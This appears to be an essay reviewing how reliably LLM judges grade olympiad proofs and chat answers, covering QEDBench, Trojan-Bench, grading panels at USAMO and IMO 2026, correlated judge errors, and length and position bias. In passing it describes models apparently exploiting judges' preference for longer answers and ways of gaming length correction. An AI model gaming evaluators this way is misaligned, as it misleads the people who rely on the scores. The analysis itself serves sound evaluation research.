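Olympiad graders share a marking tradition that university mathematics lacks. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM judges on proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote the proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1.

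The experts' average mark was 0.795. Every judge's average was higher, ranging from 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro to 0.901 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.856. Across all subjects, Claude's marks were too high by an average of 0.06 and Llama's by 0.11. The much larger figures in the paper's abstract, inflation of up to 0.18 for Claude and 0.36 for Llama, are each judge's worst result in a single subject, which for Llama was combinatorics.

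Even these smaller averages hide many errors, because over-credit and under-credit partly cancel out. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, giving each at least 0.9. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest to the experts' rate among the seven judges, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

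These rates are well above GPT-5's 14.6% in the 48-proof test, partly because the standard is different. Here the experts gave a failing score of 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated mistake, so a judge that gives such a proof 0.9 has falsely accepted it, even though the disagreement is over a minor flaw. In the 48-proof test, all the GPT-OSS proofs had critical errors.

The judges' bias varied a lot by subject. They were most generous in combinatorics, while in complex analysis DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, and that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps that judges require to be written out. As with the fire-safety judge, the bias probably also depends on how many answers are right. Models did badly in combinatorics (Claude Sonnet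 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems) and very well in complex analysis, so combinatorics had more wrong proofs for judges to over-credit.

A difference in the written rules can't explain the false acceptance rates above, because they come from judges using the same rubric as the experts. That rubric allows a proof to cite standard graduate-level theorems. The judges also graded every proof with a stricter rubric that penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them, but switching rubrics made little difference. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67, and Llama's false acceptance rate from 74.8% to 72.1%.

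However, unwritten rules may explain part of the gap. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts often took off at least half the marks when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip its central step, even though they were using the permissive rubric. A judge that followed the rubric as written would look lenient by comparison.

The judges also had to reply with only a number. A model that reasons before it replies, such as GPT-5.2 Pro, can still check the proof first. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't reason before replying, so it had to mark a whole proof without working through it, which may explain some of its leniency. A second prompt asked each judge to explain its mark after it had given one, so the explanations may not be the real reasons for the marks.

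Some of the judges' marks are clearly wrong. One proof in abstract algebra had to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but the argument assumed this. An expert gave it 0.5. All seven judges missed the circularity, and several gave the proof full marks. Another answer contained only a restatement of the theorem and a promise to prove both directions, and it broke off in the middle of a word. The experts gave it 0, but five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. The judges didn't need any mathematics to see that the proof was missing, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's explanation for its 0.75 even mentions that the text is cut off.

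Other cases are more debatable. One problem was to prove that any cut in a graph (the set of edges between two groups of its points) is a union of minimal cuts. GPT-5 Pro's proof assumed that the graph was finite. The expert gave it 0.25 because the theorem also holds for infinite graphs, while several judges gave it full marks. Many courses use "graph" to mean a finite graph, and a lecturer on such a course might well agree with the judges.

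### Planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in proofs, whereas all the studies above used errors that models happened to make. The researchers started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, picked a target mark at random, and introduced errors such as logical gaps, misapplied theorems and small slips in calculation until the marking scheme would give that mark. The resulting dataset, Trojan-Bench, contains 48 flawed or intact proofs. Two annotators marked them independently, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, and were within a point of each other on 85% of the proofs.

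No LLM judge matched the kappa of 0.76. Among judges given the reference solution and the marking scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, reaching 0.69 when Ospanov and colleagues averaged 16 of its marks for each proof. With only the problem and the proof, no judge got above 0.53. The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 is small for a sample of 48 proofs. The drop to 0.53 is more worrying, because outside competitions there is often no solution or marking scheme to provide. The 20 models in the study included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, but none of the frontier models of late 2026, which may do better.

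The judges erred in opposite directions. When each graded every proof once with the full materials, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 scored proofs 2.24 points out of 7 too high on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.69 too low. Over repeated runs, the average errors were +1.94 and −0.62. On the single-run figures, replacing one judge with the other would change a model's score on the same proofs by almost three points per problem, or about 40% of the marks.

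Removing the solution and marking scheme reversed some judges' biases. Over repeated runs, Kimi-K2.5 went from 1.94 points too many to 1.00 too few, and GPT-5 from 0.96 too many to 0.60 too few. In ProofBench, by contrast, every judge was most generous when it had no materials. Trojan-Bench's random target marks may explain the difference. Olympiad graders rarely give 3 or 4 points, as student results at the 2025 USAMO showed, but many Trojan-Bench proofs are meant to earn middling marks. A judge that spots the flaw and gives 1 point, as an olympiad grader might, will count as too strict if the target was 4. With the marking scheme, the same judge can award points line by line and may award too many.

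Asking for more marks did little to correct the bias. Gemini 3 Pro was 1.35 points too generous with one attempt and 1.38 with a majority vote over 16. Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a different question. In their method, the judge first writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair a given mark looks, over 16 rounds. To decide which mark to rate next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

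average rating so far + *c* × √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of the round, *n* is how often the judge has already rated that mark, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for marks that the judge has rarely rated, so a mark with one unlucky rating gets another chance. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's bias to 0.34 and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Kimi-K2.5's bias fell from 2.24 to 0.20, but its kappa only reached 0.35, so it was still marking individual proofs badly even though its errors nearly cancelled out. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with problems that have neither.

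### Research-level proofs

New research has no marking scheme, and sometimes only a few people can judge the proof. One QEDBench problem was of this kind, and the human marks for it are hard to defend. An expert comment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt begins "The solution is wrong", because the construction it proposes appears to be impossible. The attempt still received 0.75, the rubric's mark for proofs with one small, contained mistake. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the right research paper and summarised it. It received 0.5, with the comment that this should not count as a proof but that such a hard problem deserved some points. For another attempt, the expert gave 0.25 and admitted not having fully read the relevant paper. An LLM judge that correctly gave all three attempts 0 would appear too strict by an average of 0.5.

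Experts can also change their verdicts on research proofs, or disagree about them. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, ten questions from their own unpublished research. They kept the answers encrypted while AI developers tried to solve the questions. OpenAI at first thought that its model's answer to the second question was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers published their comments and other mathematicians examined the proof. Google DeepMind asked outside experts about the answers from its research agent, Aletheia, and reported six of the ten as correct by majority opinion. The six included its answer to the eighth question, on which the experts were split.

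Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this. In a language such as Lean, the author writes each step precisely enough for a small program to check that it follows from the earlier ones, so nobody has to estimate a false acceptance rate for individual steps. How confident or well organised the text looks doesn't affect the result. The program would reject the circular argument about rational numbers and the proof that stops in the middle of a word. It would also have stopped Claude 3.7 at the words "continuing this logic", because it accepts a general claim only with an argument that covers every case.

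People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In the dispute over infinite graphs, a Lean version would have to specify whether the graph is finite. Lean could then confirm a proof of that version, but a person would have to decide whether it was the right version. Lean also gives no partial credit for an almost complete proof, so a benchmark that uses it counts only finished proofs.

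The other drawback is that models have to write in Lean, which was a severe handicap in 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best specialised model they considered, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition. Gemini-2.5-Pro, writing ordinary prose for human graders, solved almost 83% of a subset of 114 problems. A more elaborate system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50% in formal proofs, so the handicap was shrinking quickly. Another option is to translate a finished prose proof into Lean, but in 2025 Ma and colleagues described automatic translation as brittle and extremely challenging. A failed translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong, so a grader that relied on translation would under-credit sound proofs that the translator couldn't handle.

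## Panels of model graders on the 2026 olympiads

In spring 2026, few models could write formal proofs well enough to make human or LLM graders for prose proofs unnecessary. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, reports that even GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of a set of recent research statements in Lean. For two of that year's olympiads, evaluators graded prose proofs with panels, in which several LLM judges mark the same proof separately and a fixed rule combines their marks.

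### MathArena's panel at the USAMO

MathArena is run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, some of whom had also worked on the USAMO 2025 test. For USAMO 2026, they first had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro draft a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, with instructions to allow for different routes to a proof. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on a valid approach, and the researchers substantially revised most of the drafts by hand. After the grading, they concluded that they had still underestimated how much the rubrics mattered, because small phrasing issues had often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks.

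Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every proof in a common style, cutting redundancies and using formal mathematical language without changing the mathematics. This makes it harder for a judge to reward layout or recognise a proof's author. However, the rewriting model may also fill a gap in a proof unnoticed, and every judge would then read the repaired version. The researchers checked by hand that Gemini had followed its instructions.

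GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each proof from 0 to 7 with the rubric, and could run code to check algebra and calculations. If the three marks were within two points of each other, the proof received the lowest, since the researchers had found LLM judges too generous. If the marks were further apart, each judge saw all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. Marks of 7, 7 and 5 therefore gave a 5, while 7, 7 and 3 led to a second round. The researchers had intended a margin of one point, which would have sent 7, 7 and 5 to a second round too, but a bug widened it to two.

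Disagreements went back to the judge models. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand, with the judges' explanations beside them. On the two geometry problems, where many models had written pages of algebra, they assumed that the judges had together found every relevant issue, and mainly checked that the same issue led to the same deduction in each proof.

For three of the tested models, *Beyond Benchmarks* also gives the score that each judge would have awarded alone.

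| Proofs by | After human review | Panel | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Each model made four attempts at each of six problems, for a maximum of 168 points, so one point is worth 0.6%. Human review changed the panel's totals for Gemini and Opus by one point each and did not change GPT-5.4's.

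Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 overscored their own proofs by 11 and 12 percentage points, respectively, but Gemini overscored Opus's proofs by even more, 19 points. A judge can overscore a proof only where it has lost points, and Opus's proofs had lost the most. Opus awarded nearly the same share of lost points to both models, 20 of the 89 that its own proofs had lost (22%) and 10 of the 43 that Gemini's had lost (23%). Gemini awarded 44% of the lost points on its own proofs and 36% on Opus's, which leaves room for only a modest self-preference.

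This kind of lenient grading also shrinks the gaps between models' scores. GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by 48 percentage points on the reviewed marks, but the lead would have been 29 points with Gemini as the only judge.

The panel did well largely because it included GPT-5.4. When the lowest mark is used, the strictest judge usually determines the score, and here the strictest judge was also the most accurate. GPT-5.4 alone would have been off by a total of one point across the three models, compared with two for the panel. Averaging the three judges' marks would have put Opus at 57%, ten points too high. A panel still gives some protection to an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best, but that protection comes from using the lowest mark. If all three judges had been accurate but a little noisy, the same rule would have made the scores too low.

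The reviewed marks are also not a fully independent check. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the human mark matched the panel's on almost all solutions. Experts who work separately agree much less often. The two annotators in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the proofs. Proofs with planted errors are probably harder to agree on, but the MathArena reviewers had also read the judges' explanations, which probably drew their marks toward the panel's. If all three judges missed an error, a reviewer could easily miss it too. On the geometry problems, a third of the exam, the procedure assumed there were no such errors.

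A few errors missed by the graders could not account for the models' improvement on the USAMO. The best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on that exam, and a year later GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026. Missed errors could affect a close comparison between two models, but the MathArena researchers warn against using such small sets of problems for that anyway.

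### Claude Opus 5 at the IMO

Four months later, Anthropic used a similar panel to grade its own model, Claude Opus 5, on the IMO. The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model followed on 24 July. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems without tools. Anthropic reran one attempt with less reasoning because the model had used up its output limit of 256,000 tokens.

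A model wrote a rubric for each problem, and Anthropic's staff checked it against solutions that were already public. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then assessed each solution separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three judges accepted it, and they accepted all 24.

Human experts also graded one solution to each problem. Anthropic had specified in advance that this would be the first solution in the packet, so nobody could pick the best-looking ones. The experts gave all six solutions the full 7 points, for a total of 42. The gold medal cutoff was 29.

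Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, an obvious weakness when the model under test is also Anthropic's. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, were also the ones that graded too generously in the MathArena table, and this panel did not include GPT-5.4, which kept the MathArena panel accurate. The unanimity rule is strict only if at least one judge is strict. The third judge, Mythos Preview, could have been, but Anthropic gives no error rates for it or for the panel as a whole.

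### What six correct proofs can show

Six agreements out of six sounds reassuring, but it is a small sample. Suppose that the six solutions were independent random draws from those the panel accepts, and that a share *q* of the accepted solutions are wrong. The chance of drawing six correct ones is then

(1 − *q*)⁶,

which falls to 5% when *q* is about 39%. So at one-sided 95% confidence, up to about 39% of accepted solutions could still be wrong.

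The draws weren't independent, since the experts marked exactly one solution per problem, but this makes little difference. Nine of the 24 solutions could have been wrong, with two on each of three problems and one on each of the other three. If the first solution in the packet was equally likely to be any of the four, the experts would then have seen six correct ones with probability (1/2)³ × (3/4)³, or 5.3%. With ten wrong solutions the chance is at most 3.5%. The same standard therefore allows for up to nine wrong solutions out of 24, or 37.5%, an uncertainty the experts could have removed by marking the other 18 solutions.

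The sample's second limitation is that all six solutions were correct. The human marks are evidence about Opus 5, and they suggest that the panel doesn't reject many good proofs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it accepts wrong ones. A larger number of correct proofs would not fix this. Anthropic would have needed to give the panel some failed proofs, for example from an older model.

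The reported score of 42 doesn't depend on the panel, because the experts marked a complete set of six solutions, chosen in advance, as they might mark a contestant's paper. The claim that Opus 5 could solve every problem four times out of four does depend on the panel.

Other results make that claim plausible. On ArXivMath, a MathArena benchmark of research questions with definite final answers, Anthropic reports 90.8% for Opus 5 without tools. An evaluator can compare these answers with a key, so a judge's leniency toward proofs affects the score much less. At the 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, the official human graders used the students' rubrics to grade proofs by an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, working inside a larger proof-writing system. It scored 86%, enough to rank among the top three human participants.

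As with GPT-5's verdicts, a panel's leniency matters less when most of the proofs are right. If 90% of Opus 5's solutions were right, and the panel accepted all of those and half of the wrong ones, only about 5% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. So most of the 24 are probably correct, but the evidence for that is how well Opus 5 does elsewhere.

*deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, by the coding agent company Cline, reports another test on IMO 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Cline also relied on LLM grading and kept each model's best score on each problem from several attempts. Keeping the best score gives a lenient judge more chances to accept a wrong proof. If its errors were independent, a judge that accepts 15% of wrong proofs would have a 56% chance of accepting at least one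 of five wrong attempts. GPT-5 accepted GPT-OSS's failed proofs at about that 15% rate.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel can catch wrong proofs that a single judge would accept, provided its judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges accepts 15% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept the same wrong proof only about 0.3% of the time. But if they all accept the same wrong proofs, the second and third judges add nothing.

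Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how closely judges' errors are related. One test used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges about which is better. They had the same judge vote several times on each pair, with some randomness in its output, and calculated the correlation between its errors. A correlation of 0 means that the votes go wrong independently, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

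More votes therefore barely helped. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is not a very fair test, since a majority vote can't be expected to help a judge that is right less than half the time. If its errors had been independent, three votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44%. Yang and colleagues' predictions of accuracy for all their single-model panels are better evidence. These were typically off by 8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9 on a second dataset when they assumed independent errors, but by less than 1 point on both when they accounted for the correlation.

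Their model assumes that every item has its own probability of fooling a judge. When the correlation is high, most items fool the judge either nearly always or almost never. The same model can show what correlation does to a unanimity rule. If one judge accepts a share *f* of wrong proofs and the correlation is *ρ*, three judges all accept a wrong proof with probability

*f* × (*fs* + 1)(*fs* + 2) / ((*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)), where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

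The table applies this to a judge that accepts 14.6% of wrong proofs and rejects 4% of correct ones, the rates estimated earlier for GPT-5.

| Error correlation | Wrong proofs that all three accept | Correct proofs that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.7 | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.95 | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 4.0% |

If the judges' errors were independent, requiring a unanimous vote would almost eliminate false acceptances, but it would also reject more good proofs. At an error correlation of 0.7, it removes only about a third of false acceptances, and at 0.95 the panel is hardly better than one judge.

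These correlations come from repeated votes by one model on short answers, whereas the olympiad panels combined different models and graded proofs. Different models probably share fewer errors than repeated votes by one model do. Yang and colleagues also tried panels of different models and found them less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent, but didn't report a correlation. The correlation for Anthropic's panel could be well below 0.7, though it is unlikely to be zero.

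Judges on a panel can share causes of error. They all read the same rubric, so one badly worded line can mislead them all, as happened at MathArena, where the judges also read the same rewritten proof. On Anthropic's panel, two judges came from the same developer and may have been trained on much of the same data.

The USAMO 2026 marks show that a mixed panel can still work. GPT-5.4 withheld marks that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 gave too freely, so the three judges can't all have been making the same mistakes. But the published totals don't show how often Gemini and Opus were too generous to the same proof. If this happened often, a panel of those two would have scored Opus's proofs far above the 47% they deserved. If they were usually too generous to different proofs, taking the lower of their two marks would have corrected most of the error even without GPT-5.4.

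In MathArena's second round, judges read each other's evaluations, so they are no longer independent. A careful judge might correct the others or be persuaded into a mistake. Yang and colleagues tried something comparable by letting pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated with a much stronger judge, the accuracy of the pair's decision rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the last. Pairs from the same family or with two strong judges gained between 0.5 and 5 points. Even the large gains are uncertain. The software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for the first answer and didn't save the original text, so part of the improvement could come from replies that became readable later.

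### When judges agree more than people do

Correlated errors among a panel's judges are hard to notice because they look like agreement. A study of legal reasoning is one example, although its human marks are too noisy to prove the point. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared the assessments with the court's own reasoning. They scored how comprehensively each assessment covered each of four legal steps, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

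Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two graders. On comprehensiveness, the judges' alpha was 0.41 and the students' was 0.09. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were consistent with one another but followed a pattern the models shared, and were not a valid substitute for people.

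An alpha of 0.09 means that the students agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Their raw scores were still within a point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale. With so little variation, it is hard to tell from the data whether a student could distinguish a better assessment from a worse one.

That also limits how well any judge could have done. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of

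3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23.

A judge that measured the quality of every assessment perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 (√0.23) with that average. Compared with this ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fairly good and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. The ceiling is a rough estimate, but it shows that much of the apparent gap between judges and people may come from noise in the human scores.

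The judges didn't always agree with each other. On conciseness, their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11. Claude scored the assessments about half a point lower than the students did, and DeepSeek almost half a point higher. But all three judges and all three students ranked the three prompts in the same order. Raina and colleagues could have used the panel to choose the best prompt, but not to decide which individual assessments a lawyer should trust.

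## Length, formatting and authorship in judged comparisons

Many everyday chatbot questions lack the definite steps that a grader can look for in an Olympiad proof or a court case, so evaluators often have a judge choose between two answers. Length, layout or a familiar style can sway the judge's choice.

AlpacaEval's developers measured how much answer length affected its scores, then tried to remove the effect. The benchmark has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

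In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had six models answer the instructions in three ways: normally, with an added request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information. The judge gave them these win rates.

| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
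| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

A single sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. Claude 2.1 normally scored just below Mixtral and GPT-4, but when asked for detail it scored higher than both did with their normal prompts.

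AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length, because people in the data they examined showed a similar preference for longer answers. That was reasonable for a tool used in developing one model, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, anyone could raise a model's score by making it wordier.

Grader error doesn't explain all of the swing in the table, since a detailed answer may include something useful that a concise one leaves out. Nobody collected human votes on these answers, so the experiment shows that length affects the score but not how much of that effect is unjustified.

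### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Dubois and colleagues then tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability:

chance of winning = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψ* × *γ*),

where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so a total of zero gives 50%. The three terms stand for the following:

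- *θ* is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline.
- In the length term, *d* is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
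- In the instruction term, *γ* reflects how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* how much that matters when this model is the opponent.

Dubois and colleagues estimated *γ* jointly from all the models on the leaderboard and the other values separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability for every instruction, and averaged the results.

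Suppose a model has *θ* = −0.5 and *φ* = 1, and there are only two instructions. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first and two standard deviations longer on the second.

| | First instruction | Second instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 | |
| Instruction term | +0.30 | −0.30 | |
| Chance of winning | 64% | 54% | 59% |
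| Chance of winning at equal length | 45% | 31% | 38% |

The model beats the baseline on the raw score and loses clearly at equal length.

With the real data, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It had less effect on some other models. Claude 2.1's spread fell only from 15 points to 12 (18.2–30.3%), and asking it for detail still raised its score by 5 points.

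The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, had a higher win rate than Claude 3 Opus before the correction (34.9% to 29.0%) and a lower one after it (30.0% to 40.4%). The biggest drops in rank were among open models trained on preference judgments, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that such models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

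To check that the new ranking was better, Dubois and colleagues compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could still be luck (p = 0.07). The result is nonetheless encouraging, because removing the effect of length brought the judge closer to voters who like long answers themselves.

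### Padded answers and answer order in 2023

Adding words without adding content is a more direct test for length bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had already done this with answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information. They then put the reworded list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list with every point repeated.

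Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. Yet the AlpacaEval judge whose verdicts shifted so much was a later model in the GPT-4 series. The two tests used different judges and very different numbers of answers, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4 could recognise plain repetition and was responding to other features of detailed answers, some of which may have been useful.

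Zheng and colleagues also found that judges often preferred whichever answer came first. They generated two answers to each question with GPT-3.5, so that the answers would be similar in quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
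| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's problem was apparently a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it gave the same verdict 56.2% of the time and leaned towards the second answer instead of the first. The test was deliberately hard, since some pairs were so similar that people couldn't have chosen between them either.

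Position bias is much easier to control than length bias, because an evaluator can change the order of two answers without changing their quality. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer twice, treating anything else as a tie. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which stops the bias from favouring either model on average but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

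### Human voters like length too

Chatbot Arena uses human votes, so any mis-scoring there does not come from an LLM judge. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into a score for each model. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

In August 2024 the site's operators, LMSYS, added style to this calculation. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four new terms, for the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

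Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two otherwise equal models, one unit on the normalised length scale would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists.

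An advantage of a few points per vote can reorder a leaderboard where scores are close. When style was controlled for, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their ranks.

So a judge that prefers longer answers may still agree with human opinion, and agreement with ordinary voters doesn't show that a judge has ignored style. Only agreement with qualified people who check the content would show that. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which the site published under its new name, LMArena, extends the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

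The site, now called Arena, has since begun using human votes to build automated graders too. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its AutoEvals, introduced on 30 July 2026, rank models with reward models based on millions of user preferences. A reward model is trained to predict which answer people would prefer. Unless its developers correct for style, it can learn the voters' preference for longer answers.

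### When the longer answer deserves to win

A longer answer is often better because of the information it adds. An answer about cleaning a showerhead with vinegar may be longer because it warns that vinegar can damage some finishes. If a model regularly adds such warnings, its longer answers will win more often, and they should. But the regression uses only the lengths and verdicts, so it attributes the extra wins to length and removes them, which makes the model's adjusted score too low.

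LMSYS acknowledges this problem. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Because the analysis is observational, with no random assignment of lengths, it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness. LMSYS proposed randomised trials as the next step.

The same weakness lets a developer cheat in the opposite direction. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was an appropriately low 3.7%. A simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well with longer answers. They then added a penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the figure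 to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

Which score to use depends on the question. Someone choosing a chatbot will read its answers at their actual length, so a length-controlled score doesn't describe what they will get. A developer who wants to know whether new training improved the content or just made the answers longer needs the controlled score. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points and its controlled win rate by 1.6. Publishing both figures would let readers see that nearly all of the gain was associated with length, and that someone should check what the extra text contains.

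Some evidence suggests that judges' preferences are a poor guide to content in general. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared these preferences with more concrete measures of whether models behave as intended and found no correlation. Evaluators can remove style differences before judging, as MathArena did by having a model rewrite every proof in a common format. For chat answers, however, rewriting risks deleting the detail that made the longer answer better.

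### Twenty-one judges in 2026

The early findings on order and padding came from models too outdated to choose as judges today. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer models in March and April 2026, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They collected about 541,000 judgments on expert-voted comparisons from MT-Bench and on JudgeBench and RewardBench.

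Position bias is measured here as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins when every pair appears in both orders. A judge unaffected by position scores 0. The table also shows how often swapping the answers changed the verdict on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where most questions have objectively right answers.

| Judge | Position bias | Verdict changed, MT-Bench | Verdict changed, JudgeBench |
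|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
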